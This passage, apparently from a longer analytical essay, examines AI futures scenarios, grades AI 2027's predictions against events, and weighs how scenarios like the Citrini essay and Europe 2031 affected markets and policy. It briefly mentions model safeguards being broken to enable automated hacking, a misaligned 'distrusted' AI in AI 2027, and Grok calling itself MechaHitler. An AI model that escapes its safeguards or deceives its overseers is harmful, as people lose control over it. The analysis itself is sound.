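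The finished scenarios by Özcan and colleagues branch into alternative endings from a shared early history. In "The Plateau", progress has been slowing when a company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In one ending the run achieves little, AI shares crash, and people get used to cheap, modest AI that they can run at home. In the other the run succeeds, and a competitor soon releases the weights of a similar model with safeguards against tampering. A research collective breaks the safeguards by December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Together, the two endings illustrate more easily than a single story could that a technical success can leave the world worse off if everyone else gets access to it before defences are ready.

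### Two British sets, three years apart

The British government has used the same method twice. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) grew out of preparations for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 but only became public in April 2025. Officials grouped 27 uncertainties into five and gave each two extreme outcomes, which allowed 32 combinations. They eliminated all but 13 as implausible or incoherent, and experts voted to help choose the final five. The office published a replacement, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026.

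| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Main uncertainties | Five | Six |
| Possible outcomes for each | Two extremes | A scale from 1 to 5 |
| Least capable AI in 2030 | Answers requests, with a human overseeing it | Writes nearly all code but is weaker than skilled people at open-ended work |
| Most capable AI in 2030 | An early AGI that improves itself and can set its own goals | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
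| Largely favourable scenario | None, on purpose | "Augmented Growth" |

The most important change is to the least capable AI in the scenarios. In 2023 officials could still imagine reaching 2030 with systems that did little more than respond to requests. By 2026, four years before the date in the title, AI agents were already carrying out long tasks by themselves, which ruled out that future. A department that had used the first set to prepare for slow progress would have been planning for something that could no longer happen. Anyone who publishes a set like this should say when they will revise it.

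The sixth uncertainty is job losses, which the first set had treated as part of how widely people use AI. Separating the two made it possible to describe futures with similar technology but very different effects on workers. In "Augmented Growth", people remain involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In "Transformation Economy", companies replace large numbers of office workers, unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad.

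The first set had no pleasant futures because officials assumed no new British policies, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require some. The second set makes the same assumption but includes "Augmented Growth" for balance. However, a minister could take that scenario as evidence that things might turn out well if the government does nothing.

The second set also has the problem from the small example. Its most capable AI appears only in "Take-Off", which scores 1 out of 5 for both security and international cooperation. An official can't use the set to test a policy against extremely capable AI that is well controlled, or that arrives while countries are cooperating.

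Users can narrow the coverage further. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the five scenarios and left out the two in which progress slows. It assumed AI would be highly capable because it wanted to know how the health service would use such AI and who would profit. That is a reasonable question, but one of the scenarios it dropped was "Open Frontier", in which attackers with widely available AI generally get ahead of defenders. Hospitals hold sensitive records and can't easily shut down, so this scenario would have been a useful test for them even though its AI is less capable.

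### Testing policies against the futures

Officials stress-test a policy by asking, for each future, whether it still works, who benefits or loses, and what they would have to change. The Government Office for Science suggests two further exercises. In one, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the other, they add a shock, such as finding that nobody can evaluate the safety of a general-purpose system across all its uses, even though everyone had agreed on safety checks.

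The Centre for Future Generations used its five scenarios to assess European policy proposals. Evaluators rated more than 40 proposals on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each scenario, and chose their ten favourites. The Centre kept 20 that did well across the scenarios. The table reduces the Centre's comments on six of these to three grades, where "high" stands for words such as "critical" and "essential".

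| Policy | Plateau | Big AI (a few dominant companies) | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified European capital market | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Fast, risk-taking research agencies | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| AI experts in government | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Common rules for deploying AI | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
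| Special zones for building data centres | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Plans for a shrinking tax base | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Hiring experts is useful in every scenario, because a government needs to understand AI whether it is regulating a monopoly or negotiating a treaty. Tax reform matters most if AI replaces so many workers that income from wages collapses. If progress stalls, the reform would take a lot of political effort to address a problem that hasn't appeared.

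The Centre selected these policies for doing well across the scenarios, which partly explains the lack of bad results. The grades also measure a policy's usefulness without subtracting its cost. This matters for data centres, which are expensive to build and could stand half empty in the Plateau. The Centre prefers special zones with quick permits and existing power connections, partly because private investors would then decide how much to build and the public would risk less money.

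An invented example shows why costs matter, and why a planner can't always do without probabilities. Suppose Europe could pay for a giant public computing centre or create special zones, with these net benefits in billions of euros:

| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing centre | −8 | +4 | +20 |
| Special zones | −1 | +3 | +9 |

If the three futures are equally likely, the computing centre is worth more on average, at about €5.3 billion against €3.7 billion for the zones. A planner who refuses to risk losing more than €2 billion in any future would choose the zones. Suppose instead that the planner accepts that risk and thinks Big AI and Takeoff are equally likely, but isn't sure how likely the Plateau is. If the Plateau has probability *p*, the average value in billions of euros is 12 − 20*p* for the computing centre and 6 − 7*p* for the zones. The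 zones are better on average if *p* exceeds 6/13, or about 46 per cent.

Neither the Centre nor the British government assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Centre wanted policymakers to take every future seriously instead of focusing on the most likely one. This works well for a cheap policy that helps in every scenario, such as hiring experts. But an official deciding on the computing centre has to judge whether the probability of the Plateau is above or below 46 per cent and, without the scenario writers' help, will end up guessing.

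The Centre warns governments against adopting only some of the 20 policies, because many depend on one another, and says that doing so may not bring even partial results. But it rates the capital market and the tax reform as politically hard to achieve, and some of the others need the agreement of many national governments. The evaluators tested how each policy would perform if AI developed differently. They would also need to test how the adopted policies would perform if Europe took up only 12 of the 20, without the capital market.

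## Scoring a scenario against events

Some of the dates in *AI 2027* have passed, so critics can compare part of the story with what happened. This is harder than scoring a list of forecasts, because most sentences in a story describe a scene instead of predicting a number. Critics first have to turn those descriptions into claims that could prove false, preferably before looking at any results.

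### Turning sentences into claims

A gradable claim needs a quantity, a threshold, a deadline and an agreed source for the answer. *AI 2027* nearly meets this standard in predicting that AI will score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the deadline is unclear. Most readers would take "mid-2025" to mean around the end of June. One of the scenario's co-authors, commenting on an early outside check called *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, admitted that the team had meant the end of August and had never made this clear.

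The scenario came out on 3 April 2025, so one reading of the deadline allows about three months and the other about five. If AI had reached 85 per cent on 31 August, a critic would have found progress going at 60 per cent of the predicted speed using the earlier deadline, but exactly on schedule using the later one.

Partial successes cause similar trouble. State of AI Report, an annual review whose editors grade their own predictions, has sensible rules. Each prediction specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline. The editors never change the wording afterwards, and they publish a reason for every verdict. They counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among their ten forecasts from 2025. The success rate is 20 per cent if partial hits count as misses and 70 per cent if they count as hits. The editors advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

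A claim should not be scored before its deadline. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* follows this rule for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. With 18 months left, the scorecard lists that prediction as open, even though AI has become good at coding.

### The February 2026 grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the first nine months of their own scenario. They graded numerical predictions separately from qualitative claims. For the numerical predictions, they used a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

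| What they measured | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | A central run of the timeline model | Slightly longer | 1.04 |
| The same time horizon | The published graph, which had a bug | Shorter | 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
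| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October (OpenAI) | Behind |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Steady growth | About the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on schedule |

A critic can calculate a multiplier in two simple ways. If events fall short of a target at the deadline, the critic can divide the actual gain by the predicted one. The best SWE-bench score rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, which gives about 0.19. If events reach the target late, the critic can divide the time the scenario allowed by the time it actually took. OpenAI's value rose from $300 billion when the scenario came out in April to $500 billion by October. The scenario allowed two months for this rise, but it took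 about six, which gives 0.33.

Multipliers from such short periods are unstable. By the end of 2025 the best SWE-bench score was 81 per cent, a gain of nine points in nine months, or one point a month. The scenario had predicted 13 points in five months, or 2.6 a month. Progress on this benchmark was therefore 0.38 of the predicted pace when measured in December, compared with 0.19 in August.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent depending on the type of average. Their headline figure was roughly 65 per cent. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

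The individual averages are higher largely because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. If all seven were exactly on schedule, the mean would be 0.75 even if the other eight averaged only about 0.53. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose categories because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

An older forecast supports their choice. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted Scott Alexander's retrospective on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines. Her estimates of company spending and the price of computing power were close, but she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. A scorecard that weighted the three inputs equally would have given the model a respectable score and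 hidden the error that made its dates wrong.

These two authors preferred the method that gave their own scenario the lower score, though they had an obvious reason to be generous. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outsider, arrived at a higher one. It found in autumn 2025 that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August had happened by the end of September, which is five months of progress in six, or a pace of about 0.83. The writer acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The choice of claims probably affected this score more than the grader's loyalties did.

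The authors may even have graded themselves too harshly on how much AI speeds up research. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The authors then lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. By their revised estimates, the speed-up grew during the year, but only to about the level they had originally estimated for the start of the year. In a comment, the AI Futures Project said that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, and that nobody has good measurements of the speed-up.

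### Grading the qualitative claims

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. *AI 2027* had described personal assistants that could order a burrito but struggled to attract regular users, and coding agents that were already changing programming. Both descriptions were fairly accurate. The scenario also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack, but this didn't become common. The AI Futures Project counted the prediction as correct in spirit because people were giving agents more independence. That is reasonable, but a stricter grader would have scored the parts of the prediction separately and marked one wrong.

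Some claims were too easy to deserve credit. For example, the scenario says that AI companies train their models to follow a written specification of how to behave, but its authors note that this was already true when they published it. A critic should leave such claims out of the scoring, since a scenario can contain any number of them and each would raise its score.

Vague wording also makes a claim hard to mark wrong. *AI 2027*, for example, says companies will update their models "frequently" instead of finishing training once and for all. Its authors gave themselves credit because releases had become more frequent, but a reader who had imagined models learning from each day's news would have given them a B or B minus.

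The hardest prediction to score was that the most extreme incidents of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would not recur. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. A footnote in the scenario had excluded anything that users prompted an AI to do, but Grok's behaviour was only partly prompted. The authors called the incident a potential counterexample and left the question unresolved. The footnote was useful because it was written before the incident, so it could not have been an excuse added afterwards.

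### Stretching the dates

A pace multiplier can also correct the forecast. *AI 2027* depicts a takeoff over the course of 2027, which starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, these periods become:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32.3 months, which ends in December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 50.8 months, which ends in June 2029

So the takeoff moves to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the grading, which said that more data had come in and that preliminary analysis now put the pace at about 75 per cent. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. The choice of average and the date of the grading change the result considerably:

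| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | July revision | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of individual predictions, February | April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

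This arithmetic assumes that reality will stay behind by the same proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect that, because they thought growth in companies' computing power and staff would slow. When they accounted for this using their newer timeline model, their estimate for the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Dividing by 0.65 also stretches the takeoff from 12 months to about 18, but there is little reason to trust the longer estimate. The takeoff's length depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement, and a slow year on software benchmarks is weak evidence about that.

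### Behind schedule and five months ahead

In November, nine months after the first grading, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They judged that AI was speeding up AI progress about as much as their scenario had predicted it would five months later.

Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.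 METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Adding 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, to the original rate of 1 gives 1.72. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a figure by November.

The authors moved their forecasts a long way in response. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50 per cent chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

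The February and November results can both be right. The February grading measured how far AI had come by the end of 2025, while the November estimate concerns how much AI was speeding up progress in autumn 2026. AI can be behind a scenario's schedule while progressing faster than the scenario predicts. For example, suppose AI is three months behind, counted in months of progress at the old rate. If it now improves 1.7 times as fast as it used to, and the scenario has it improving 1.4 times as fast, it gains 0.3 months on the scenario every month and catches up in ten months.

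The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is a speed-up of 1.9, which is higher than the 1.7 inferred for Anthropic but covers only research on AI software. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so faster software research raises the overall rate by less. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), doubling the overall rate requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. On the same assumptions, a software speed-up of 1.9 gives an overall speed-up of 1.45 to 1.6, which is below the 1.7 for Anthropic and would put reality ahead of the scenario.

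### How much of this the public can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, as Cotra points out. The five-month lead depends heavily on that judgement, as these combinations show:

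| METR's estimate of total acceleration | Acceleration due to AI if its share is 80% | If its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of the alternative analyses) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest of the alternative analyses) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

With the central estimate and a 50 per cent share, reality would be roughly on the scenario's schedule instead of ahead of it. With all developers' models included, it would be behind schedule. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

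There is good evidence that something has changed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also tried several other ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But several of these methods extrapolate from reports by Anthropic's staff or from Anthropic's own graph of how much work it has automated. They may all agree because Anthropic is unusual, or because its employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

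Figures from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, point the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared them with the forecasts. He found that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the original *AI 2027* projected tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI reported from its own research work, and 114 times as long as Google reported. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

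The same scenario can be on schedule in one comparison and wrong by a factor of a hundred in another because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually score them, while real research work is messier. The scenario's timeline model used METR's measure, so the February score of 1.04 is a fair grade for the prediction as written. Naam objects that the measure is a poor guide to whether AI can take over research, and the whole scenario depends on AI doing so.

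Naam discusses two replies: that Anthropic might be far ahead of its competitors, and that some of the tasks might be impossible for anyone. Comparable data from Anthropic would help to test the first reply, and Naam calls it irresponsible of the company to withhold the evidence. Better benchmarks may not settle the matter soon. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

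Mowshowitz, who had long expected fast progress, thought the authors had gone slightly too far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He also asks why anybody needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace, which is a fair question for forecasters who changed their minds overnight. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had guessed that it would be hard to know by the end of 2026 whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. This still seems true for anyone outside the companies, because so much of the evidence is secret.

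### Comparing *AI 2027* with other forecasts

A pace of 65 or 75 per cent is hard to judge without a comparison, since other forecasters may have done worse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81, so *AI 2027*'s optimism about that benchmark was common. However, they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, while *AI 2027*'s figure was nearly right.

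*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the widest comparison so far, covering 18 months of forecasts. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

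Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, based partly on an independent comparison of revenue. The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then. But his overall figure of 70 to 90 per cent comes from the authors' August update, so it doesn't independently confirm their own assessment.

Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 per cent by September. He had also given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given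 a median answer of about 2054.

A scorecard for *AI 2027* misses surprises like these because it covers only what the authors chose to predict. They had registered no forecasts for most of the benchmarks they now consider important, and most of those benchmarks didn't exist when they wrote the scenario. Scoring a scenario's omissions is difficult, but a critic can at least list the year's biggest developments first and then check how many appear in the story.

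Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* was a harder test, because he wrote it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and covered five years. Its record is good, though he overestimated AI persuasion and didn't expect AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts until 2025. Meta had a system that ranked in the top tenth of players by late 2022. Alexander's overall impression was that the post got nearly everything right, but he gave no list of claims or pace multiplier that would allow a comparison with *AI 2027*.

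Many people have written predictions about AI, and readers remember this post largely because it did well. Its success is still good evidence that Kokotajlo is a better forecaster than most, but somewhat weaker evidence than if people had singled him out in 2021. This selection effect is smaller for *AI 2027*, because it was famous before anyone could grade it.

### From a correct trend to the right ending

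*AI 2027*'s most accurate predictions so far are about revenue, coding agents and task length. These results support its account of how fast AI would improve, but people who don't accept the rest of the scenario, such as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, also expect rapid improvement. We therefore can't tell from growing revenue whether their view or Kokotajlo's is right.

One missed prediction could matter a great deal to the plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In February they put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader asked which company they meant, since different companies lead at different things, and how they could grade the claim without naming one. The miss has no pace multiplier and doesn't affect the 65 per cent, but OpenBrain's lead allows a few people in one company to decide whether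 to carry on with a system they distrust. If several companies were at the same level, one of them slowing down might achieve very little.

Because the scenario's company is invented, graders can also choose which real company to compare it with. They took revenue and valuation from OpenAI, the SWE-bench score from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the November acceleration also from Anthropic. Using whichever company is ahead is a natural way to grade a story about the leader, but OpenBrain leads in everything at once and no real company does. Following one company throughout would give a lower score.

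Claims about whether AI shares its makers' aims are the hardest to grade. As another reader of the February grading pointed out, nobody can mark "the model was aligned" as correct the way they can a benchmark score, and a failure may become visible only when something goes badly wrong. *AI 2027*'s two endings share a history until OpenBrain has to decide what to do about its distrusted system, so even accurate predictions about 2025 or 2026 can't show which ending is more likely. Better evidence would come from how companies behave when tests give them reason to distrust a model that is speeding up their research, especially whether they stop using it while a competitor is close behind.

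## Judging what a scenario does to its readers

A scenario about people can change what those people do. If investors sell their shares after reading about a crash, they help cause it. A government that reads about a disaster may prevent it, so a useful scenario can end up looking wrong. On a scorecard, these cases look like ordinary hits and misses, so a critic also has to ask who read the scenario and what they did next.

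### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small investment research firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, a story about an economic crisis caused by AI working too well. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak.

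The trouble begins in software, where AI coding tools become so good that companies can threaten to build their own programs, which forces their suppliers to cut prices. The suppliers lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and because they pay for software by the user, the suppliers sell fewer licences after each round of layoffs. Meanwhile, AI agents start shopping on people's behalf. They compare every price and avoid card fees, which hurts businesses that depend on customers' habits or on transaction fees, such as DoorDash and American Express.

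Laid-off professionals then spend less, or take gig work and push down wages there. Companies that sell to them respond by buying more AI and cutting more jobs, in a loop "with no natural brake". Software companies default on loans from private lenders, and some of the lost money is life insurance customers' savings. By the end, investors doubt whether even borrowers with excellent credit can repay their mortgages.

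A reader can check some of this with the essay's own numbers. Its example company used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million that staff lose, AI suppliers receive $15 million and the company keeps the rest. Total spending in the economy falls only if the new recipients spend less of this money than the staff would have. If the staff would have spent 90 per cent of it and the new recipients spend half, total spending falls by $12 million, or 40 per cent of the lost wages.

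The essay also says that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. It estimates that white-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of that spending. If 2 per cent of them stopped all such spending, the total would fall by about 1.5 per cent. To reach the essay's figure, the people who lost their jobs must have been spending two to three times the white-collar average, or their frightened colleagues must have cut back too. The essay describes both effects but doesn't show how they add up to 3 to 4 per cent.

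### How far the essay moved the market

On the Monday, several companies that the essay had named fell sharply. Readers posted some of the figures in a LessWrong thread on *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, and The Edge Singapore reported that a fund of software shares lost 4.8 per cent. How large the effect looks depends on the comparison:

| Company | Fall that day | Fall beyond the S&P 500's 1.04% | Fall beyond the software fund's 4.8% |
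|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | 6.2 points | 2.4 points |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Mastercard | 5.8% | 4.7 points | 1.0 point |

The essay's effect looks large when measured against the whole market, but most of it disappears when measured against software shares. Neither comparison isolates the essay's effect. If the essay also pulled down software shares, the last column subtracts part of that effect.

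On the same day, Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and IBM's shares fell 13 per cent, their worst day since 2000. The writer Nassim Taleb also warned of bankruptcies in the software industry. Investors were worried about tariffs too, but a tariff scare would normally hurt retailers, which import heavily, and TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* lists retailers among the safe havens. According to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026), technology shares had been falling in waves since 30 January, when Anthropic released a set of workplace tools.

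The timing also leaves the essay's role uncertain. The essay came out on Sunday, but *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) notes that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before it fell. The essay may have spread from trader to trader through the morning, or the fall may have had a different cause.

Researchers usually estimate the effect of news on a share by comparing the change in its price with a statistical model's prediction. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that these estimates are inaccurate when the model leaves out something that moves prices. The error is especially large in volatile periods and when the timing of the event depends on market conditions. Both problems probably apply here, since an essay about the collapse of software companies would have spread faster among investors who were already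 selling their shares in those companies.

In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) doubts that the post contained any news. He asks whether the analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had really never considered AI until a blogger mentioned those companies. He suspects that traders read the post, got scared and sold the shares it named. The example of DoorDash supports his suspicion, because the company's profits come from its network of customers and drivers, and programmers could have copied its app long before AI.

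The essay probably contributed to the fall in the share prices of companies it named, but there is little basis for blaming it for the whole market's fall, and none for blaming it for IBM's. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was about right to suggest that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

In the essay's scenario, software companies cut staff and buy AI because their shares have fallen by 40 to 60 per cent and their boards want answers. A real sell-off would put real boards under the same pressure, so the essay could help cause what it warns about. The actual fall, on a single Monday, was much smaller than 40 per cent.

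### The economists' replies

Most of the economists who replied thought the essay failed to follow where the money would go. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), asks where AI companies' revenue would come from if hardly anyone could afford to buy things. He expects prices to fall as unemployment rises, which would make people's savings worth more. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues that the essay covers only the first step, in which workers lose income, and leaves out what people would buy once services became much cheaper.

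The trading firm Citadel Securities published a longer rebuttal by Frank Flight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports Flight's argument that the crisis requires wages to collapse while the owners of capital spend none of what they gain. Flight also argues that replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, and that the extra demand would raise its price until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks. This is a good objection to how quickly the essay's crisis unfolds, though the effect would weaken as companies built more data centres. Flight's evidence that job adverts for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year is less useful, because the story's worst losses come in 2027.

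These replies leave part of the scenario unrefuted. Smith points out that the scenario makes two claims, that AI will destroy many jobs and businesses and that this will crash the economy, and most of the economists attack the second. Lichtenberg also describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Something similar could happen with AI without any collapse in spending. Cowen allows for this when he writes that the economy keeps going whether or not people find the distribution fair.

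Cowen's falling prices would also hurt anyone with a large debt. If prices and wages both fell by 20 per cent, the share of a worker's pay that goes to a fixed mortgage payment would rise by a quarter. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that the Federal Reserve and Congress could respond by sending people money. Another replied that they might not do it in time, and that even a 95 per cent chance of getting it right leaves a 5 per cent chance of disaster. An investor could reasonably insure against that. The preface presents the essay as a way to prepare for unlikely but severe losses, and the essay is much easier to defend as that than as a forecast.

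### *Europe 2031* and its political readers

Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues wrote *Europe 2031* (2026) to influence governments rather than to explain a risk to investors. The eight writers describe themselves as AI researchers, think-tankers and investors, and the Arq Foundation in Brussels published their work in June 2026. Daan Juijn had also worked on the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, but *Europe 2031* has a single storyline, in which Europe loses.

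The story runs from January 2025 to March 2031 and follows Caroline, a Brussels official who can't persuade her colleagues to invest in AI. Europe misjudges how fast AI will move, how much it will change and how easily Europe can catch up. America comes to control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power, while China dominates robotics. *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message*, a summary by Science Business, describes how Washington rations Europe's access to computing power, and how America and China both press Europe over ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need. An epilogue set in 2034 describes what Europe could have done.

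The authors want Europe to deregulate data centre construction, and even to host centres owned by Amazon and Microsoft. Co-author Alex Petropoulos argues in ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* that the world can build only so many data centres a year, so Europeans should ask how many of them they want in America. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that researchers at a conference in Leuven dismissed the idea. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, told the magazine that Europe shouldn't copy the American model because of its consequences for safety.

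Luck may have helped the scenario spread. TechDefused's *Europe 2031 scenario goes viral and refocuses debate on EU AI sovereignty* notes that the scenario appeared a day before the Trump administration blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model. The block made a story about America cutting Europe off from AI look prescient. Pearl (2026), drawing on Guardian reporting, writes in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* that members of the European Parliament read the scenario and that it informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats.

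Pearl also points to a New York Times interview from May 2025 in which Vice President Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. The scenario therefore reached the top of the American government, but we don't know from this what Vance concluded. A reader in his position could decide that AI companies need restraint, or that America has to beat China. The second conclusion would worry people like Ngo who think that assuming a race helps to cause one. To establish influence, a critic would need to find a decision that changed, such as a budget line or a clause in a bill, and somebody involved who can explain why.

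### Too much power for a story

Pearl thinks these scenarios have a bad influence and the genre should end. He once wrote a book of hypothetical disasters and told readers not to base decisions on it, but some asked him for advice anyway. His main complaint is that writers pick an apocalyptic ending and invent only the steps that lead there, while readers take the result as a prediction.

The complaint fits Citrini's essay fairly well, since its authors began by asking how success in AI could be bad for investors. It doesn't fit *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors drafted one period at a time without a fixed ending. But however a scenario is written, Pearl's experience with his own readers is a good reason to doubt that a disclaimer solves the problem.

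Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, argues in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that stories about AI in general make the technology's current path seem inevitable, even though it results from human choices. He adds that language models learn from these stories, so the stories can affect how the models behave. Anthropic has deliberately used this effect by training some models on fiction in which AI assistants give sound advice. If Finn is right, a widely copied scenario about a deceptive AI could influence later models as well as human readers, but nobody has shown that any particular scenario has done so.

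Researchers in this area use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of the future that guides what institutions fund and regulate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts: a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for accelerating technology, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. They conclude that each kind of narrative presents AI's course as settled and so rules out some policies. People who fear extinction favour central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile.

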